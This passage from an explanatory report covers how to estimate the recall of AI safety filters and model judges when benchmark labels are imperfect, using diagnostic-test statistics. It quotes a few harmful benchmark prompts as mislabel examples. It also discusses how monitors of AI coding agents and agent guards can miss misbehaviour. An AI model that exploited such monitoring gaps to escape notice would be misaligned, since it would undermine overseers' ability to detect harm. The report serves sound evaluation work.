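| 29 (3.0%) | 6.0% |
| 66 (6.9%) | 9.5% |

The de-noised rate is closer to the truth than the original 9.5% if there are at most 31 hidden prompts (3.2%). Astroware's own review gives some reason to think there are fewer. The adjudicators found only 3% of the supposedly harmless prompts that the filter flagged to be harmful, and the prompts that a working filter lets through should be harmful less often than those it flags. If the adjudicators judged correctly, the true miss rate under the constitution was therefore probably between 3% and 6%, and the correction was an improvement. However, this conclusion relies heavily on the 3% figure, and another developer's review suggests that harmful prompts with harmless labels are more common.

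### GLiGuard and the prompts that benchmarks call safe

GLiGuard is a small filter (0.3 billion parameters) from Fastino Labs. *GLiGuard* reviews the filter's errors on five prompt benchmarks, all of which Astroware also used. Fastino's researchers read a subset of these errors and printed examples of each kind. They say a "notable portion" of the false alarms had questionable labels, but they give no counts from which to calculate a rate.

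The messages that the benchmarks label as safe include "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", a question about whether a dead body will float, and a discussion of putting something into a person's food or drink so that it arouses less suspicion. GLiGuard flagged all three, and the researchers conclude that its true false-alarm rate is lower than the measured one.

The conclusion is reasonable for those prompts, but the same examples cast doubt on the miss rate because they show that the labellers sometimes missed harm that was stated quite openly. The researchers found these cases only because GLiGuard had flagged them, and any harm that GLiGuard also missed stayed among the agreed negatives. GLiGuard's genuine misses included harmful requests set inside long fictional stories, which a hurried labeller might also overlook.

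The review makes the opposite argument about apparent misses. Some of the "harmful" labels it disputes are plainly wrong, such as the one on a request for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins. Others are harder to judge. The Aegis 2.0 benchmark, for example, contains fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which labellers marked unsafe after reading the whole conversation. GLiGuard processes one message at a time, so it lacked the context needed to flag them. Excluding these misses is fair when measuring how well the filter classifies a single message, but misleading when measuring how much harm gets past it in use, because the conversation was still harmful.

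All the apparent misses that the researchers examined from OpenAI's moderation benchmark were first-person accounts of injury or self-harm. The researchers call the filter's "safe" verdict defensible, and this is true for a filter meant to stop harmful instructions. But a company that wants to direct distressed users to help would want the same messages flagged. Fastino did not calculate a corrected score from any of these judgements, and its published results use the original labels.

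### Fewer mislabels in HaloGuard 2.0

Astroware used adjudication differently in its next release. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a filter that scores a language model's answer while the model is still writing it, so that an application can stop the text partway. The researchers reviewed 3,107 errors made by an intermediate version of the filter. They attributed 66.6% to the filter itself, 19.4% to benchmark mislabels and 18.1% to policy disagreement. The total exceeds 100% because some errors had two causes.

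For HaloGuard 1.0, the share of mislabels was 51.5%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one review covered prompts and the other covered answers, mostly on different datasets. The first review also had no category for policy disagreement, so it may have counted benchmark labels as wrong when the benchmark only followed a different policy. The second review separated mislabels from policy disagreements. Together they account for at most 37.5% of its errors, well below the 51.5% for HaloGuard 1.0.

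The difference shows how much a corrected miss rate can depend on the reviewer, even when the filter's output is the same. On six English benchmarks with about 6,000 unsafe answers, the released filter missed 19.5%, or roughly 1,170. The rate would fall to about 16% if a reviewer cleared 19.4% of those misses, and to about 5% if a reviewer cleared 77%, as in the HaloGuard 1.0 review.

Lenin and colleagues published neither kind of corrected score. They report 19.5%, and they quote the earlier filter's uncorrected error rates. They used the adjudication for training instead. They set aside the mislabels and policy disagreements, sorted the genuine errors by type and generated new examples to fix them. This keeps the reviewers' opinions out of the test labels, but some of the errors came from the six benchmarks on which they then scored the finished filter. Although they screened out copies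 and near-duplicates of the test items, the new examples still targeted the kinds of mistake that those benchmarks expose. The filter may therefore do less well on benchmarks that played no part in its training.

### Blind relabelling at FAR.AI

FAR.AI, a research organisation, tests whether AI models can be made to help with dangerous requests. It uses an automated evaluator to score whether each answer gave real help. The evaluator's accuracy can be measured like a safety filter's, although it doesn't block anything. A miss is a harmful answer that it scores as harmless. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared the evaluator's scores with human labels for 600 answers from four models.

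Five members of FAR.AI's testing team labelled the answers. They first labelled the same 10 examples, discussed where they differed and refined the instructions, then divided the 600 answers evenly among themselves. Under the refined instructions, an answer counts as harmful only if it gives specific, usable guidance towards the original request. Whether the answer opens with a refusal or a cheerful "sure" does not affect the label.

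| | Label: harmful | Label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags | 186 | 10 | 196 |
| Evaluator lets through | 74 | 330 | 404 |
| Total | 260 | 340 | 600 |

The miss rate on these labels was 74 / 260, or 28.5%. Reviewers then relabelled all 84 disagreements. They saw the request and the answer but not the evaluator's verdict or the first label. They judged 16 of the 74 misses to be harmless and 2 of the 10 false alarms to be harmful. The miss rate fell to 58 / 246, or 23.6%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 2.9% to 2.3%.

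Blinding removed one obvious source of bias, and the results look different from Astroware's. The reviewers overturned 22% of the apparent misses and 20% of the apparent false alarms, roughly what ordinary slips on difficult cases would produce without any change of policy. Timm and colleagues also reviewed every disagreement, whereas Astroware reviewed about three quarters of the misses and fewer of the false alarms. The main text of their report quotes the lower miss rate and states that it comes from adjudicated labels. An appendix gives the full tables from before and after adjudication, with confidence intervals, and others could not check the effect without them.

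The tables by model show how much a few labels can matter. The first labellers marked five of the 100 GPT-5.5 answers in the sample as harmful. The evaluator had flagged none of the five, so its miss rate for that model was 100%. The blind reviewers judged all five harmless, which left no GPT-5.5 answers labelled harmful and made the miss rate undefined. Nobody rechecked the 93 GPT-5.5 answers that both the evaluator and the first labellers had called harmless. If just one of them was harmful, the miss rate would be 100% again.

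The review also changed the comparison between the two models that produced harmful answers. The reviewers overturned 8 of the evaluator's 29 apparent misses for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 3 of 40 for Grok 4.3. Before the review, the evaluator seemed to miss a larger share of Gemini's harmful answers (31.5% against 24.5%). Afterwards, the two rates were nearly equal (24.7% and 23.0%). With so few harmful answers, the intervals overlap widely in both tables, so neither table is good evidence of a difference between the models.

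FAR.AI's sampling creates a separate problem. For Gemini and Grok, it selected about equal numbers of answers that the evaluator had flagged and had let through. This gives labellers plenty of harmful answers to examine, but the resulting miss rate applies only to that artificial mix. On the adjudicated labels, 58 of the 206 unflagged answers from these two models were harmful, or 28%. If the evaluator flagged 20% of all their answers instead of about half, and the flagged and unflagged answers otherwise resembled those in the sample, its miss rate would be about 54%, a much larger change than the relabelling made.

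### How many wrong labels FAR.AI's review may have left

Timm and colleagues did not calculate how many overlooked harmful answers would cancel their correction, but the number can be worked out from their tables. The reviewers cleared 16 of the 74 apparent misses and confirmed 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms as harmful, so the break-even formula gives 16.8 answers. If about 17 of the 330 agreed negatives (5.1%) were really harmful, the true miss rate would be back at 28.5%. If the agreed positives contained wrong labels at the same rate as the agreed negatives, 14 harmful answers among the agreed negatives would be enough.

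The report contains one clue to whether 17 is realistic. A second person independently labelled 20% of the sample, or 120 answers, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa measures how much better than chance two labellers agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 43% of the first labels were "harmful". Two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 51% of the time, so a kappa of 0.80 corresponds to observed agreement of about 90%, or about 12 disagreements in 120 answers. If the labellers make mistakes independently, and at the same rate on harmful and harmless answers, an error rate of about 5% per label would produce that many disagreements.

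This happens to match the break-even rate, but the match alone doesn't show that the correction achieved nothing, because wrong labels are more common where the evaluator disagreed with the labeller than where it agreed. An error rate of 5.2% means about 31 wrong labels among the 600, and the blind review changed 18. If all 18 changes were right, about 13 wrong labels remain among the 516 answers that nobody rechecked. If those are spread evenly, 8 are harmful answers among the agreed negatives and 5 are harmless answers among the agreed positives. The miss rate would then be 66 / 249, or 26.5%, which is slightly closer to the original 28.5% than to the adjudicated 23.6%.

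The estimate is rough, because 12 disagreements in 120 are compatible with an underlying disagreement rate from 6% to 17%. At the low end, the blind review would already have caught every wrong label. At the high end, about 24 harmful answers would remain among the agreed negatives. The 17 needed to cancel the correction is above the best guess of 8 but well within the plausible range. Kappa also cannot detect mistakes that both labellers make. FAR.AI's labellers worked from the same instructions and were not subject specialists, so they could easily have missed the same technical details. Any shared mistakes would add to the 8.

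FAR.AI may already have the data for a better answer. If its second labels covered the sample evenly, about 66 of the 330 agreed negatives have a second label. The team used those labels only to calculate kappa. Counting how many of the 66 the second labeller marked harmful would directly check, on a small sample, the part of the table that the blind review skipped. At the break-even rate, the count should be about three.

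## Choosing the standard that the filter is judged against

Every reference standard contains some errors. As in the evaluation of diagnostic tests, these errors can raise a filter's measured recall if the filter tends to make the same ones, and lower it if the filter doesn't.

### One filter, measured at 57% and at 92%

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 messages are truly harmful, a prevalence of 5%. A filter catches 400 of them (80% recall) and wrongly flags 190 of the 9,500 harmless messages (a 2% false-alarm rate). The reference standard is an annotator who recognises 450 of the harmful messages (90%) and wrongly labels 190 harmless ones as harmful (2%). Although the annotator is more accurate than the filter, 190 of the 640 messages labelled harmful (30%) are actually harmless.

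If the filter and the annotator make mistakes independently, the filter flags 80% of the 450 messages that the annotator correctly labelled harmful, which is 360. It also flags 2% of the 190 that the annotator wrongly labelled harmful, which is about 4. Its measured recall is 364 / 640, or 57%.

Now suppose that the filter makes every mistake the annotator makes. The 100 harmful messages that the filter misses include all 50 that the annotator misses, and both raise the same 190 false alarms. The filter then flags 590 of the 640 messages labelled harmful, so its measured recall is 92%.

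| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed positives | 364 | 590 |
| Apparent misses | 276 | 50 |
| Apparent false alarms | 226 | 0 |
| Agreed negatives | 9,134 | 9,360 |
| Measured recall (true value 80%) | 57% | 92% |
| Measured false-alarm rate (true value 2%) | 2.4% | 0% |

As with the chlamydia cultures, the reference's false alarms cause all of the drop to 57%. Without them, measured recall would be exactly 80%. They also account for most of the rise to 92%, since measured recall would be 86% if the filter shared only the reference's false alarms and 63% if it shared only the reference's misses.

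The error grows as harmful messages become rarer. On a benchmark where half the messages are harmful, the two figures would be 78% and 89%. At the 0.05% prevalence that OpenAI estimated for signs of suicidal thinking, they would be 4% and 99.8%, because nearly all the "harmful" labels would be false alarms.

Noisy labels therefore do not always make a recall figure conservative. Torrance (1994) warns that scoring junior clinicians against a fallible senior one will generally overstate the juniors' error rates, but this applies when their errors are independent of the senior's. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which an imperfect reference overstates a test's sensitivity. The reference detects half of all infections and never gives a false positive. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% scores 80% against it if the two tests' errors are independent,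 but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients.

### What each standard gets wrong

A single annotator overlooks some problems. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people read the same 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, but both flagged only 8 of the same conversations. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. Random misses would do little harm to a recall figure, but people are more likely to overlook subtle problems, and a filter probably is too.

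An expert panel can correct one member's mistakes by majority vote. If three annotators as accurate as the one in the example voted independently, the majority would recognise 97% of harmful messages and raise false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless ones. The filter's measured recall would be 78%, close to the true 80%. Voting does not help when all three lack the same knowledge, for example if none of them recognises the name of a chemical used in explosives. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) found that panels' methods for reaching a verdict varied substantially between medical studies, and that many papers described parts of the procedure unclearly or not at all.

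A written policy makes labels more consistent and lets outsiders dispute them. But labellers who follow it strictly can only record whether a message breaks a rule, so they label a harmful message harmless if no rule covers it.

A language model judge is cheap enough to run on every item, including the agreed negatives that human reviewers usually skip. But its mistakes are more systematic than a tired annotator's. If it misreads one disguised request, it will probably misread most others of the same kind, and a filter built on a similar model may well misread them too.

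An evaluator who judges a filter by observed consequences does not need an opinion about what might happen. Zhang and colleagues mention an agent benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the intended one. For an agent guard, an evaluator could check whether a command destroyed anything the user wanted to keep. But a blocked command has no consequences, so the evaluator cannot use the outcome to confirm that the guard was right to block it. Some harm also appears late or is never discovered, and some reckless actions cause no harm.

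Consequences can also be the wrong standard for judging a decision. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) raises this problem with criminal trials. Acquitting a defendant who committed the crime is factually wrong, but it is correct under the rules of evidence if the evidence was too weak to convict. An agent guard faces a similar problem when a user clearly asks to delete a folder but has named the wrong one.

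Testers can avoid most labelling by planting harmful items that they wrote themselves. The resulting recall applies only to the kinds of harm they thought of, and the planted items may contain accidental clues. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audited six benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise a dangerous situation, usually from a photograph and a request. In one, the dangerous photographs tended to be larger. A rule that called every image with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe was right 82.3% of the time, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models tested. On a corrected subset, the rule did no better than chance. A filter could likewise achieve high recall on planted items by picking up on how the testers wrote them.

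### A judge that noticed problems and reported none

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many of the coffee agent's real problems an automated quality check caught. The agent was in commercial use, but the researchers' software generated the test conversations, which were weighted towards difficult scenarios. Human reviewers read the full transcripts, and their judgements were the reference standard.

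In the first batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automated check had caught two, or 22% (95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a larger batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the check had caught none. The researchers estimate the overall figure at about 18%, but call this an order-of-magnitude estimate because the batches counted different things.

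The language model acting as judge could see the problems, as its notes on another set of 220 conversations show. It described a suspected bug in 125 of them, and 114 of these notes were about the shopping cart or the step at which the customer confirms an order. The scoring form had only three categories (the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The form had no category for safety, although in one scenario a customer with dairy in the cart announces a dairy allergy and confirms the order anyway.

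The final pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a hard-coded rule, so all 220 conversations passed. The one-in-five figure therefore describes the whole system, including the form and the software around the model. The researchers did not match the judge's notes to the defects that people had confirmed, so the model's own recall could be much higher.

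Zhang and colleagues argue that errors in the human labels could only have hidden a larger gap between people and the check. That is true of defects the reviewers missed, but defects they recorded by mistake would make the check look worse than it was. In a later batch, a second reviewer confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected problems. Such mistakes hardly matter for the 0 out of 23, which would still be zero if some of the 23 were removed, but they matter more for the 2 out of 9.

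### References that share the filter's origins

Incorporation bias arises when the filter's own output, model or policy helps form the reference standard. In medicine, the test under evaluation is sometimes one of the criteria for the final diagnosis. *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (2016) examines this bias in a protein test that is already part of the standard for diagnosing Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. Under the FDA's definition, a reference standard cannot include the new test's result.

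Leaving a safety filter's verdict out of the reference standard may not stop the two from sharing mistakes. The judge model may come from the same family as the filter and fail to recognise the same slang. The developer may have used the judge to label the filter's training data, in which case the filter has learned to copy the judge's mistakes. Or the filter and the reference may follow the same policy, as in Astroware's review of HaloGuard, so both miss any harm the policy omits.

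Partial overlap can also make measured recall correct by coincidence. In the worked example, measured recall rises steadily from 57% to 92% as the proportion of shared errors grows. If about two thirds of the annotator's errors were shared and the rest independent, measured recall would be 80%, which is the true value. This would happen only because the independent errors lowered the figure as much as the shared errors raised it, and they might not cancel out in the next evaluation.

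The bias is particularly serious when a developer compares its filter with a rival's. In a simulation of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference strongly distorted the difference between two tests only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not. A judge related to one of the filters creates this situation, and two filters that both have a true recall of 80% could then have measured recalls of 92% and 57%.

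A developer can check for shared errors with a sample of carefully verified labels. If errors are independent, the judge should recognise the same proportion of harmful messages whether the filter caught them or not. In the shared-error example, the annotator recognises all 400 harmful messages that the filter caught but only 50 of the 100 it missed.

### Adjusting for known errors in the reference

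If the reference's false-alarm rate is known, a formula published by Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) can recover the filter's recall. With r for the reference's false-alarm rate, N for the total number of items and TP, FN and FP as in the earlier formulas:

corrected recall = (TP − r × (TP + FP)) / (TP + FN − r × N)

In the worked example, where the errors are independent, the numerator is 363.8 − 0.02 × 590 = 352 and the denominator is 640 − 200 = 440, which gives the true recall of 80%. Both are 88% of the true counts of 400 and 500, because the reference's recall minus its false-alarm rate is 0.88, and this factor cancels out in the division.

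The formula requires a very accurate value of r when harmful items are rare. If the developer believed the annotator's false-alarm rate was 1% instead of 2%, the corrected recall would be 66%. At 3%, it would be 102%.

The formula also requires the annotator's errors to be independent of the filter's. In the example, where they share all their errors, the corrected recall is 131%, which is clearly wrong because recall can't exceed 100%. If they share only their misses, the formula turns a measured recall of 63% into 89%, which is believable but 9 points too high.

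*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared this formula, by Staquet and colleagues, with a later one by Brenner. On data from a screening test for precancerous cells, sensitivity was 65% before correction, 89% with Staquet's formula and 50% with Brenner's. In simulations with independent errors, Staquet's formula was accurate at moderate prevalence, while Brenner's was worse than no correction. Neither worked when errors were clearly correlated. On a dental dataset with a prevalence of about 5%, Staquet's formula produced sensitivities of 104% and 109%.

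### Combining several references

A composite reference standard combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. The choice of rule matters a great deal, as the worked example shows when the composite consists of annotators who each have 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, and everyone's errors are independent:

| An item counts as harmful if | Reference's recall | Reference's false-alarm rate | Filter's measured recall |
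|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator says so | 90% | 2% | 57% |
| Either of two says so | 99% | 4.0% | 46% |
| Both of two say so | 81% | 0.04% | 79% |
| At least two of three say so | 97% | 0.1% | 78% |

Counting an item as harmful if anyone objects to it nearly doubles the false alarms and gives the worst estimate in the table. In *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) found that a common composite of this kind is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect reference only if none of its component tests gives false positives and the composite's errors are independent of the new test's. According to *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, adding more tests can make a composite less accurate, and the resulting estimates vary with prevalence.

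The typhoid paper still recommends a standard composite, and in its example correlated errors changed the composite's estimates far less than those from a single component. Against the composite, the new test's sensitivity was 52.5% when its errors were independent and 53.2% when they were correlated with those of one component. Against that component alone, it was 80% and 96%, respectively. The composite's estimates were much further from the true sensitivity, so they wouldn't show how many infections a test misses, but their consistency could be useful for comparing studies of similar populations.

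### Estimating errors without any trusted labels

Latent class models treat the truth as unknown and estimate it from the pattern of agreement between tests. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do this with only two tests by applying both to two populations with different prevalences. The unknowns are two error rates for each test and a prevalence for each population, six in all. They can be calculated because each population's two-by-two table supplies three independent proportions, which gives six observed values.

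In each population, with p for its prevalence, the probability that both tests are positive is:

P(both positive) = recall₁ × recall₂ × p + false-alarm rate₁ × false-alarm rate₂ × (1 − p)

The products are valid only if the tests' errors are independent among infected people and among healthy people. Each test must also have the same error rates in both populations.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1%. Among sanatorium patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the miss rates were 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method worked well here. But two skin tests are much more alike than an X-ray and a blood test, which Hui and Walter gave as an example of tests whose errors should be independent.

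A filter developer could apply the method to ordinary traffic and to messages from suspended accounts, with the filter and a model judge as the two tests. Both assumptions would be doubtful, because suspended accounts may send more blatant messages, which are easier to catch, and the filter and the judge may share errors. If they shared errors as fully as in the worked example, and 5% of ordinary traffic and 50% of messages from suspended accounts were harmful, the best-fitting model would estimate the filter's recall at about 90%, its false-alarm rate at zero, and the judge's recall at 100%.

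Spencer explains why these models tend to understate error rates. The models define the hidden truth as whatever best accounts for the agreement between tests, so a mistake that all the tests make is treated as a correct answer. He compares model estimates with trusted data in two cases. In the first, 666 people took three hearing tests. In the second, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about failing or low grades in three different ways and checked the answers against university records.

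| Test or question | Miss rate estimated by the model | Miss rate against trusted data |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Hearing test 2 | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| Hearing test 3 | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| "Did you ever receive a grade of 'D' or 'F'?" | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| "Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade?" | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| "What was the worst grade you ever received?" | 1.2% | 25.0% |

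About a quarter of the graduates with a D or F denied it when asked directly. They probably gave consistent answers to the first and third questions, so the model classified most of the denials as true. Related AI models that all label a dangerous request harmless could cause the same error.

Statisticians have developed models that allow for shared errors, but these have more unknowns. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) notes that conventional methods need at least four tests to account for shared errors. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that choosing the wrong pattern of dependence biases the estimates, and that with few tests it may be impossible to tell from the data which pattern is right.

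Other researchers are less pessimistic. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports that ignoring dependence generally causes little bias when the shared influence on the tests is moderate. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concludes that a model that wrongly assumes independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. Both results come from simulations of medical tests, which may have less in common than a filter and a judge trained on similar text. According to NIH, the US medical research agency, Albert and Dodd later found that having trusted labels for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to what the model assumed about dependence.

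### The Rogan–Gladen correction for model judges

AI researchers have recently adopted a simpler correction that Rogan and Gladen introduced in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It converts the share of items that a test calls positive into an estimate of the share that really are:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

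Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the judge's recall and specificity from a set of items that people have also labelled, and calculate a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of that set. For a judge with 90% recall, 70% specificity and a reported rate of 30%, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled items, however many items the judge labels.

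The correction estimates how many items are harmful, not how many of them a filter catches. In the worked example, the reference labels 640 of 10,000 messages harmful, or 6.4%. The formula gives (0.064 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 5%, which is the true prevalence. The result is the same whether the filter's measured recall is 57% or 92%, because the formula does not use the filter's verdicts.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how much better than chance the judge is. A one-point error in the reported rate changes the corrected rate by 1.1 points when J is 0.88 and by 10 points when J is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method fails completely when a check reports no problems. The numerator is then zero or negative. Their own check reported none, although people had confirmed 23 defects.

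J can also depend on which model's answers the judge is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two other models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using the same error rates for both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse one was better. Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan–Gladen correction partly because it remains valid when the share of correct answers changes, but that holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

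An alternative, prediction-powered inference, also corrects an overall rate but does not need separate error rates. It takes the judge's rate on the full set and subtracts the average difference between judge and human labels on a random subset. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that its estimates vary less than Rogan–Gladen estimates in large samples.

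A developer could estimate recall by applying either correction separately to the messages that the filter flagged and to those that it let through, using human labels from each group. This removes the need to assume that the judge's errors are independent of the filter's. However, in the group that the filter let through, a small error in the judge's estimated false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimated number of misses. In the independent case of the worked example, this group contains 9,410 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The judge labels about 276 messages in the group harmful, and 186 of those labels are false alarms. If the developer estimated the judge's false-alarm rate in this group at 2.5% instead of 2%, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give about 47 misses instead of 100.

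## Finding the harmful items that the filter let through

Reviewers of a live filter usually read the items it flags, because someone has to decide what to do about them, and leave nearly everything else unread. This is called partial verification, and medical researchers often can't avoid it. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a scan for spreading cancer. Doctors can take a biopsy from a spot that lights up, but if nothing does, they don't know where to take one. Developers of safety filters could read any unflagged item, but there are far too many to read them all.

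### Misses that somebody reported

Suppose a company runs a filter on 100,000 sessions with its chat assistant. The filter flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers find that 400 of those are harmful. Complaints reveal another 20 harmful sessions that the filter let through. The company divides 400 by 420 and reports a recall of 95%.

The 400 is a full count of the catches, but the 20 includes only misses that somebody noticed and reported. A user who wanted instructions for a weapon and got them has little reason to report it. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. That share correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*,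 Davy compares the problem to the "dark figure" of crimes that never reach the police, but points out that platforms, unlike criminologists, can sample from everything that happened.

Complaints do put an upper limit on recall. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, write it as follows, leaving aside reports that turn out to be mistaken:

recall ≤ catches / (catches + confirmed misses)

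The limit holds however few people complain, because further misses can only lower recall. In their illustration, a platform removes a million items and later confirms 140,000 reports of items it wrongly left up. Its recall is at most 87.7%, even if every removal was correct. The company with 20 complaints can therefore conclude that its recall is at most 95%, but not that it is about 95%.

OpenAI has made a similar comparison for a system that monitors its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This is good evidence that the monitor catches conspicuous misbehaviour, but little evidence about misbehaviour that both the monitor and employees missed. Anthropic's test of its agent guard on 52 incidents has the same limitation.

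### Reading a random sample of the rest

To find harmful sessions that nobody complained about, the company has reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged sessions, and they find 3 harmful ones. If 0.3% of all the unflagged sessions are harmful, the filter missed about 297, and its recall is 400 / 697, or 57%.

Three is a small number on which to base an estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the harmful share (by Wilson's method, which copes fairly well with small counts) runs from 0.10% to 0.88%. That is between about 100 and 870 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 31.5% to 80%. Even the top of that range is 15 points below the figure based on complaints. Reading more sessions would narrow it:

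| Unflagged sessions read | Harmful sessions found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 57% | 31.5% to 80% |
| 5,000 | 15 | 57% | 45% to 69% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 57% | 49% to 66% |

A larger sample does not correct for reviewers' false alarms, which matter most when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions, then in the company's sample of 1,000 they would, on average, count one harmless session as harm that the filter missed. If one of the three sessions they flagged was actually harmless, removing it would raise the recall estimate from 57% to 67%. The company should therefore have someone reread those three sessions, mixed in with sessions that the reviewers called harmless, so that the second reading can also catch harm the reviewers overlooked.

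### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the general form of this calculation in 1983. It also covers studies in which reviewers checked only some of the flagged items. The steps are:

1. Divide all the items into those the filter flagged and those it let through.
2. Among the checked items in each group, work out the share that are harmful.
3. Multiply each share by the size of the whole group, which gives the estimated number of catches and the estimated number of misses.
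4. Divide the estimated catches by the sum of the two.

With n₁ and n₂ for the number of flagged and unflagged items, and h₁ and h₂ for the harmful shares among the checked items in each group:

corrected recall = n₁h₁ / (n₁h₁ + n₂h₂)

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, work through an example with 500 hypothetical patients. All have a scan for cancer, but only some then have the biopsy that serves as the reference standard.

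| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 (67%) | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The corrected figure is 67 of 117, or 57%. The uncorrected figure is too high because doctors took biopsies from 75% of the patients with abnormal scans but only 10% of those with normal scans, so most of the missed cancers were not counted. The correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

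Precision needs no correction here because it depends only on patients with abnormal scans, and 67% of those who had a biopsy had cancer. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias—Impact and Methods for Correction When Assessing Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, shows that precision needs no correction whenever the choice of whom to check depends only on the test result. A developer that reviews only flagged items can therefore measure its filter's precision, but not its recall.

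The correction also assumes that, among items with the same verdict from the filter, the ones reviewers check are as likely to be harmful as the ones they don't. Alonzo describes a study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test for heart disease, in which this assumption is doubtful. Of 487 patients with chest pain, only 78 had the X-ray of the arteries that served as the reference. Sensitivity among those 78 was 74%, and the Begg–Greenes correction lowers it to 24%.

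That large drop comes from 28 patients who had a negative ultrasound but were X-rayed anyway. Fifteen of them (54%) had heart disease, and the correction applies that rate to all 407 patients with a negative ultrasound. But doctors presumably had a reason to send those 28 for an invasive procedure, so the other 379 were probably healthier. If 10% of the 379 had heart disease, sensitivity would be about 57%. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

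The same thing could happen to the company with the chat assistant if its reviewers read 1,000 unflagged sessions from accounts already under investigation. If they found 30 harmful ones, the correction would produce 2,970 misses and a recall of 12%. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test the assumption with the study's own data, because the test would need the missing labels. If the reviewers chose sessions by something the company recorded, such as account status, the company can apply the correction separately to each kind of account. Drawing sessions at random is safer, because it makes the assumption true by design.

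Reviewers should also judge both groups by the same standard. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result had an X-ray, while most of those with a negative result got a phone call 7 to 10 days later. But 181 patients with a negative result were also X-rayed. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the figures, the share of negative results that were correct fell below the 97% needed to rule out a fracture. A developer runs the same risk if people read the flagged sessions and a cheap model judges the rest.

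### When a check finds few misses, or none

Even when its assumption holds, the correction can be too noisy to use. Cronin and Vickers vary how many of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans turn out to have cancer. The corrected sensitivity is 57% with 5 cancers, 77% with 2, 87% with 1, and 100% with none. A single patient's result, out of 500, can change the estimate by 10 points or more.

They also found this problem in published research. A study of a cervical cancer test included 435 women, 122 of whom had the reference examination. The examination found no missed cases, and the study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. They calculated that one missed case would have reduced this to 70%. A much larger heart study had 32 missed cases and a corrected sensitivity of 65%. Changing the 32 to 25 or 40 would have moved the result by only 3 points.

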